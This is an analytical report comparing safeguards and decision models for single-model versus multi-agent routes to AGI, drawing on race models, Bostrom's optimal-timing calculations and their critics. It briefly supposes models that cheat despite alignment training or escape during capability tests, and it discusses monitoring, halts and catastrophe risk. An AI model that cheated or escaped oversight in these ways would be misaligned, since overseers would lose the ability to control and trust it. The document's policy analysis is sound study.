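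Even a modest difference in how well the two kinds of research divide among agents would matter. If the parallelisation exponent λ is 0.7 for capability research and 0.5 for safety research, a hundred agents would speed up capability work about 25 times but safety work only 10 times. The developer would need about 630 agents on safety to match the capability speed-up. Human checking could widen the gap. If people have to do a fifth of the safety work themselves, Amdahl's law limits its speed-up to five times, however many agents help.

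Faster research would probably help the safeguards for a single model more than those for a network of agents. The main gap for a single model is scientific, because nobody knows how to make sure that a highly capable model will not cheat. A network needs the same science for its agents, as well as courts, insurers, common standards and agreements among governments. Agents can draft a standard in an afternoon, but thousands of firms would still have to adopt it. Because time is short, Christiano proposes slowing down now, until developers and governments have the security and institutions that would let them stop later.

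### The safeguards compared

Few of these safeguards have a published price, so the last column includes costs that follow from how they work.

| Safeguard | Where it applies | Status in late 2026 | Known or likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Single model, and each agent in a network | In use, but unreliable against cheating | Human feedback and computation; possible side effects |
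| Capability tests before release | Mainly a single model | In use; they miss much group behaviour | Delay, and the risk of an escape during the test |
| Embedded evaluators | Any system with one owner | Promised by Anthropic; OpenAI will allow some form | Staff time and access to secrets; analysing the July records used about $400,000 of credits |
| Safety cases | Mainly a single model | Established in other industries; evidence for AGI is missing | Delay or cancellation if the argument fails |
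| Pause by the developer | Single model or team of copies | Used in August and September 2026 | Weeks of lost training and a shelved release |
| Agent identity and audit ledger | Mixed ecosystem | Proposed; not available at the required scale | Watching every interaction may be unaffordable |
| Reputation and bonds | Mixed ecosystem | Proposed | Bonds many times the price of a job if detection is poor |
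| Automatic halts across a network | Mixed ecosystem | Proposed; early protocols only | Lost business during false alarms |
| Detection of patchwork AGI | Mixed ecosystem | Proposed; no agreed threshold | Repeated tests of many groups of agents |
| Shared liability, insurance and international rules | Mainly a mixed ecosystem | Proposed, with company law as a model | Premiums, compliance work and years of negotiation |

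## Formal models of the choice between speed and safety

Safety work takes time, and a rival can use that time to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

### A race in which care costs speed

Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, and that AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.4, while a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.1 scores 0.5. The less capable team therefore wins, and its AI has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

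A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and if e is 1, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, because cutting corners rarely makes up for lower capability.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The easiest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s · e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

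s = μ / (e · n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less care.

The formulas for all three cases give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
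| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the leader knows exactly how careful it can be and still win. If the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and takes care s, the second team could overtake it by taking Δ less care. The second team would then get s − Δ instead of the s · (1 − e) it gets if the leader wins, where e is the level of enmity. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when s falls to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know each other's capabilities can't make this calculation, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

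Adding teams nearly always increases the risk. The exception is a race in which capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

In the model, safety and speed trade off at a fixed rate. A reader in the discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers may need some kinds of safety to make an AI work in the real world at all. Another suggested adding a government regulator. Armstrong and colleagues mention other simplifications, such as assuming that every pair of teams has the same level of enmity and that teams move straight to the equilibrium.

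The model also assumes that the first AI decides everything. Beren, who blogs about AI, argues that where many AIs have similar power, a developer that finishes a few months late might lose only some market share. The model therefore fits a race to one dominant AGI better than the growth of a mixed ecosystem of AIs.

The number n counts teams, so 10,000 copies inside one company are still one competitor. Based on the model, Armstrong and colleagues recommend directing research towards technologies that give little reward for taking risks, but it is unclear whether this favours a single AGI or a multi-agent path. In a mixed ecosystem, an agent that skips safety checks can win business every day. A laboratory that skips them before releasing a single model may save only weeks or months, but the prize for finishing first could be much larger.

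### What changes when rivals merge

Forethought's analysis of a single western AGI project shows that it is hard to reduce the number of rivals without side effects. Merging the western projects would end the race among them, although teams inside the merged project might still compete. The merger could ease or intensify the race with China. A larger lead would let the United States slow down later, as in the race model when capabilities are public. But China might respond by speeding up, and a project justified as a way to beat China might be politically harder to pause.

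Forethought also describes benefits of competition that the race model leaves out. Rivals examine each other's systems, and some publish safety research to look more responsible. If customers want safer systems and can recognise them, developers have a reason to build them.

To stop the leading project from dominating everyone else, Forethought proposes, among other measures, making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computation used for its best model. But in the race model, this would shrink the lead Δ, and the leader would respond by taking less care. Beren points out that people who fear a single dominant AI also have a reason to race even if they can't win, because a close second makes it harder for the winner to take control. Forethought has not modelled the trade-off between accidents and concentrated power. It leans towards several projects partly because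 it puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many others do.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then pausing

In the race model, the only harm from waiting is losing the race. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concentrates on the deaths from disease and old age that will continue without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive today.

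His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it still increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

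A launch can also wait for safety research. Waiting pays as long as another year of research reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than a year of ordinary deaths costs. Bostrom derives the best waiting time as

t = (1/r) · ln[ p₀ (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the best wait is about 8 months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best wait for many other combinations, including these:

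| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits occur when research moves at an intermediate pace, because fast research finishes the job quickly and slow research makes waiting achieve little. The best wait also depends on how people value the future. In the case with an 8-month wait, discounting future years by 3% lengthens the wait to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch at once. Adding a modest aversion to risk makes the best wait 1.1 years.

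Bostrom then adds a stage between building AGI and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during this stage, because researchers can study the actual system. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of a pause, which reduces it by about 30% in under four months. The same reduction would take seven years at the 5% a year he assumes in some scenarios for research before AGI. He therefore favors "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years just before launch.

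This argument fits the single-model route better than a patchwork, because a patchwork's agents would already be working for their owners when the network became generally intelligent. Bostrom acknowledges that a launch may be gradual and spread out, and thinks his main considerations would still apply. However, a patchwork would be hard to pause in the same way.

### Whose interests count

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's own earlier work helped to establish. Haggstrom also argues that most people would not accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and is dismayed that Bostrom does not mention consent.

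In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit made a similar point about the surgery. He argued that in Bostrom's calculation a planner decides when to operate and ignores the patient's own wishes, such as wanting the world not to end. Bostrom replied that analysing the trade-offs can inform a choice without settling who should make it. He added that counting only existing people's interests was one part of a more complex view, not the view he would endorse all things considered.

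Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Others noted that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as a few powerful people using aligned AI to enslave everyone else. They also noted that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom considers better medicine and finds that it could justify much longer delays, but he does not estimate how likely such medicine is.

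The level of risk worth accepting depends heavily on whose interests count. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and found that selfish actors should accept even higher risks.

### An illustrative choice between two routes

None of these models includes an estimate of how risky each route to AGI is. Neither Bostrom nor Forethought cites a survey or forecast with separate dates or risks for a single model and a network of agents. The numbers below are therefore made up and only show what a decision would depend on.

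Suppose the fast route carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. The slow route carries a 6% risk but takes two years longer, and each year of waiting carries some other risk, h, of losing everything. The slow route is better if

0.94 · (1 − h)² > 0.90

which is true as long as h is below about 2.2%. If the delay were five years, h would have to be below 0.9%, and for ten years below 0.4%.

Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is just above the two-year limit. An average person who cared only about their own survival would therefore choose the fast route, which has a 90% chance of success compared with 89.4% for the slow route. If h includes only catastrophes that would destroy civilisation, it is probably much lower. At 0.5%, the slow route is better, with a 93.1% chance of success. So people could agree on every fact about the two routes and still choose differently, because they disagree about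 which deaths should count as a reason to hurry.

Now ignore h and suppose that a careless rival might reach AGI during the two-year delay, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the chance of this is q, the slow route's total risk is

15% · q + 6% · (1 − q)

This is below 10% as long as q is below about 44%. If h is 1% for each of the two years, q must be below about 24%.

Both limits assume that the developer values a rival's success as much as its own. If it values a rival's success only half as much (an enmity of 0.5 in the race model), the 44% limit falls to about 8%. Much of the apparent case for hurrying may therefore come from wanting to win rather than from thinking that the rival is more dangerous.

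### What a test is worth

A developer may be able to learn more before choosing a route. Suppose the first route has a 10% risk, and the second is equally likely to have a risk of 2% or 14%. The second route's average risk is 8%, so a developer that had to choose immediately would take it. If the developer could first test which figure was right, it would take the second route if the risk was 2% and the first if it was 14%. Its expected risk would then be the average of 2% and 10%, or 6%.

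The test therefore removes two percentage points of risk. If h is 1% a year, it would be worth waiting about two years for the result.

An unreliable test is worth much less. A test that is right 80% of the time lowers the expected risk only to 7.2%, which is worth about ten months of waiting. A test that is right less than two thirds of the time is worth nothing, because even a bad result leaves the second route's expected risk below 10%, so the developer would make the same choice whatever the result. Testing a network's agents one at a time may be this unreliable.

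Tests also have modest value in Bostrom's more detailed model, where a system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time they reduce the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduces the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly increases the risk. The overall benefit is never more than 3.6%, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent and rather insensitive tests. He adds that a test helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on its result.

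A test can inform the choice between the two routes only while both remain open. A laboratory can decide not to release a model that tests badly. But if testing shows a 14% risk in a network after thousands of firms have connected their agents, it may be too late to return to the single-AGI route.

### When the network is the faster route

The evidence does not show which route is faster, so the calculation has to cover both cases. If the single model is faster, choosing the multi-agent route means holding the single model back for two years while a safer network develops. The main danger is that another laboratory releases its own single model first, and the 44% limit applies.

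If the network is the fast route, the limit on h stays the same, but choosing the slow route becomes much harder because somebody has to keep the network from forming while a laboratory finishes a safer single model. Suppose the network has a 90% chance of forming anyway. If its risk is still 10%, trying to wait lowers the expected risk only to 9.6%. If an unplanned network is more dangerous than a planned one, with a risk of 15%, trying to wait raises the expected risk to 14.1%. In that case, it would be better to help build the network carefully, even though the single model would have been safer.

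A developer that does not know which route has the 10% risk and which has the 6% risk faces an average risk of 8% if it picks at random. Finding out which is safer would reduce the risk to 6%, which is again worth about two years at h = 1%. This would be a good reason to pay for direct comparisons before investing heavily in either route. In practice, the routes are harder to compare separately because agents help to build better models and better models improve networks.

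### Who can make the choice

Bostrom writes that nobody has full control over when AGI arrives. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months and says it is unclear who has it. If a laboratory with a three-month lead took a route that is two years slower, a rival would almost certainly arrive first unless it also waited. The laboratory could choose the slower route alone only if the extra time were about as short as its lead.

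A government can impose a longer delay on every laboratory in its country. It could also allow a launch only after a system met safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory than a ban, but that the standards might be hard to specify. He warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or exempt the military. A single authority might also postpone the launch indefinitely, which competition would normally prevent.

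If American and Chinese projects were nearly level, Bostrom suggests, the two governments could agree on a shorter pause, suspending large training runs for a fixed period and letting inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. An agreement that covered only training would mostly slow the single-model route, because firms could go on connecting agents built on existing models. With a two-year pause, a network that was a year behind might become the faster route. To delay both routes, the agreement would also have to cover the use of models, which would be much more disruptive.

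If a network forms unplanned, each firm decides only whether to connect its own agents. Nobody decides whether the whole network should form, so the consent that Haggstrom asks for would never be put to a vote. Governments would still influence how quickly the network formed, perhaps without intending to. Bostrom mentions chip export restrictions, data centre taxes and laws that make it harder to lay off workers as policies that would probably slow AI. Chip restrictions would slow both the single-AGI and multi-agent routes, while employment laws might matter more for a patchwork because it depends on adoption.
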